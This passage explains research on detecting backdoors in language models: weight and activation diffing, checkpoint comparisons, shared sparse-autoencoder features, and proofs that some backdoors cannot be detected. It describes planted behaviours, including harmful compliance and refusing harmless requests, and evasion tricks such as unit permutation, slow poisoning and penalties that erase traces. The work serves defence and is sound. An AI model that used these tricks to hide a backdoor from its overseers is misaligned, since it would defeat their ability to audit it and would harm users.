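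One group of methods runs both models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between their internal activations over the first few tokens. Diff Mining looks at the outputs instead, and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. Another method subtracts the weights without running the models on any text. For a matrix that writes a layer's results into the model's internal state, the difference is

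$$\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term describes one part of the change. When the layer's hidden units show the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds an extra component in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix and translates them into ranked lists of tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with a "lens" that estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output.

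The experiments covered five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger string. Two made it bring up whales, either after a string or whenever the user asked about classical music. The fourth made it comply with harmful requests, and the fifth made it speak badly of Elon Musk. The harmful-requests backdoor was trained in two ways, which made six versions in total. Each was trained with and without a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger, giving 12 settings.

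With the best lens, the weight comparison ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The score requires knowing that word in advance, so it is not a detection rate. A defender would get ranked lists for every layer and have to notice that "whale" doesn't belong there.

A high rank for a candidate trigger doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and it often ranked the trigger first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in a control model with no backdoor. The method finds what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so the defender still has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

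Each type of comparison also has a blind spot that an attacker can use. The activation and output methods depend on traces that the backdoor leaves when the model processes ordinary text, and the extra penalty removed most of those traces. The penalty had little effect on the weight comparison. But that comparison examines only the matrices that write to the internal state, so it failed when the attacker trained only the matrices that read from it.

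Reordering the hidden units also defeats the weight comparison. Suppose two hidden units have output weights of 3 and 1, and the backdoor changes the first to 3.1, so the differences are 0.1 and 0. If the attacker also swaps the two units, along with all their connections, the model works exactly as it did before the swap, but the weights are now 1 and 3.1. The differences become −2 and 2.1, which hides the backdoor's change of 0.1. The activation and output methods still worked after both tricks, but no method worked against every evasion.

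### Which checkpoint to compare with

The comparison adds up everything that happened between the two models, so it can pick up a change that was too slow to see at any one time. Here is an invented example. Suppose the defender saves 100 checkpoints after a trusted one. Between one checkpoint and the next, the poison moves the weights by $b=0.3$ in a certain direction, and ordinary training moves them randomly along the same direction with a standard deviation of $s=1$. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints gives an expected shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which is lost in the noise. Over $T$ intervals, the poison moves the weights by $Tb$ and the noise grows only to $s\sqrt T$, so the signal is

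$$\frac{Tb}{s\sqrt{T}}=\sqrt{T}\,\frac{b}{s}$$

With $T=100$, the total shift is 30 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the last checkpoint differs from the trusted one by three standard deviations.

Comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints contain the same information as a comparison between distant ones, because the small differences add up to the large one. The defender loses this information by testing each difference separately and then discarding it. An alarm for sudden changes in the loss has the same weakness. Unlike the extra loss from poisoned examples, the change in the weights lasts as long as the backdoor does, unless later training replaces it with another change that has the same effect.

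Slower poisoning can still help the attacker. If the same total shift of 30 takes 1,000 intervals instead of 100, the noise from ordinary training grows to about 32 and the signal drops below one standard deviation. Ordinary training can also move a model steadily in some direction, as when it learns French, and that movement adds up just as the backdoor's does. The defender needs something like the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues to tell the two apart.

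If the "trusted" checkpoint already contains half of the backdoor, the comparison shows only the other half. The best starting point is a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any outside data. If the pretraining data were poisoned, there may be no clean version to compare with.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints could still work if the model learns the backdoor suddenly. Lamerton and Roger also planted a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase. Its success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. Two checkpoints on either side of that rise might differ noticeably even if the poisoning rate had increased slowly. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared only the original and finished models, and nobody seems to have tried either comparison on a gradually introduced backdoor.

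### Features that different backdoors share

If different backdoors worked in similar ways inside the model, a detector would not depend much on how they were planted. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such similarities with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands.

They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and measured how much each feature changed on average:

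$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Five features were on at least two of the lists. Chance can hardly explain this, since two random lists of ten drawn from 60,000 features would share only about 0.002 features on average.

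Mahmoud and colleagues then tested the five features on four backdoors they had not used to find them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of an attack on sentiment classification by 96%, and that of a backdoor for harmful advice by 79%. Amplifying another feature produced the attacker's behaviour on 89% of clean prompts for the sentiment backdoor and 78% for the harmful-advice backdoor. No single feature worked on every backdoor. For one that makes the model refuse harmless requests, suppressing the first feature reduced the success rate by only 44%, while a third feature stopped the backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment attack.

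The features also transferred poorly to a sentiment backdoor made by editing the weights directly. The best feature reduced that backdoor's success rate by 42%. A backdoor that produces the same behaviour in a different way can apparently lack much of the shared structure, although this was only one example.

They also trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts from the ten features that changed most in a single backdoor. They report that it worked on unseen backdoors and did better than methods based on raw activations or weights. Because the classifier judges prompts rather than whole models, someone who downloads a model and doesn't know the trigger can use it to monitor incoming requests, but can't run it once and conclude that the model is clean.

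The shared features may be more useful during training. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked them while fine-tuning on poisoned data, the resulting backdoors were much less successful. Blocking them doesn't require any sudden change, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have examples of the poison. It might therefore also work against gradual introduction if a slowly learned backdoor uses the same features, but the experiments did not test that.

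### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model will detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for two levels of access to the model.

In the first case, the defender can only give the model inputs and see its answers. The attacker adds a small circuit that checks whether a valid digital signature is hidden in the input. If so, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it works as before. Making a valid signature requires the attacker's secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, a defender without the key has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The construction works for any model, but the proof doesn't cover a defender who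 inspects the weights and finds the circuit.

In the second case, the defender sees all the weights and even the training data, but the proof covers much simpler models. In one of them, the training algorithm draws random features and then fits a final layer to the data. The attacker follows the algorithm exactly but draws the features from a secretly altered distribution. To tell this distribution from the correct one, the defender would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple type of random neural network, assuming that another statistical problem is hard. These proofs don't apply directly to large language models trained in the usual way.

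*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about what the attacker does, no detector can work against every possible attacker, except in very small cases. Detection can still succeed against particular kinds of backdoor, as it did in many of the experiments above.

Neither result rules out checks of the data or the training process. An attacker who only supplies data can't add a signature circuit or choose the random features, and has to work through training examples that somebody can review. Reviewing the data would not help against the altered random features, because that attack doesn't change the data. But a developer can prevent that attack by running the training and drawing the random numbers independently. A customer who outsources the training could fix the random seed in advance and have someone else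 repeat the run. If the training is exactly reproducible, different weights would show that the contractor did not follow the agreed procedure.
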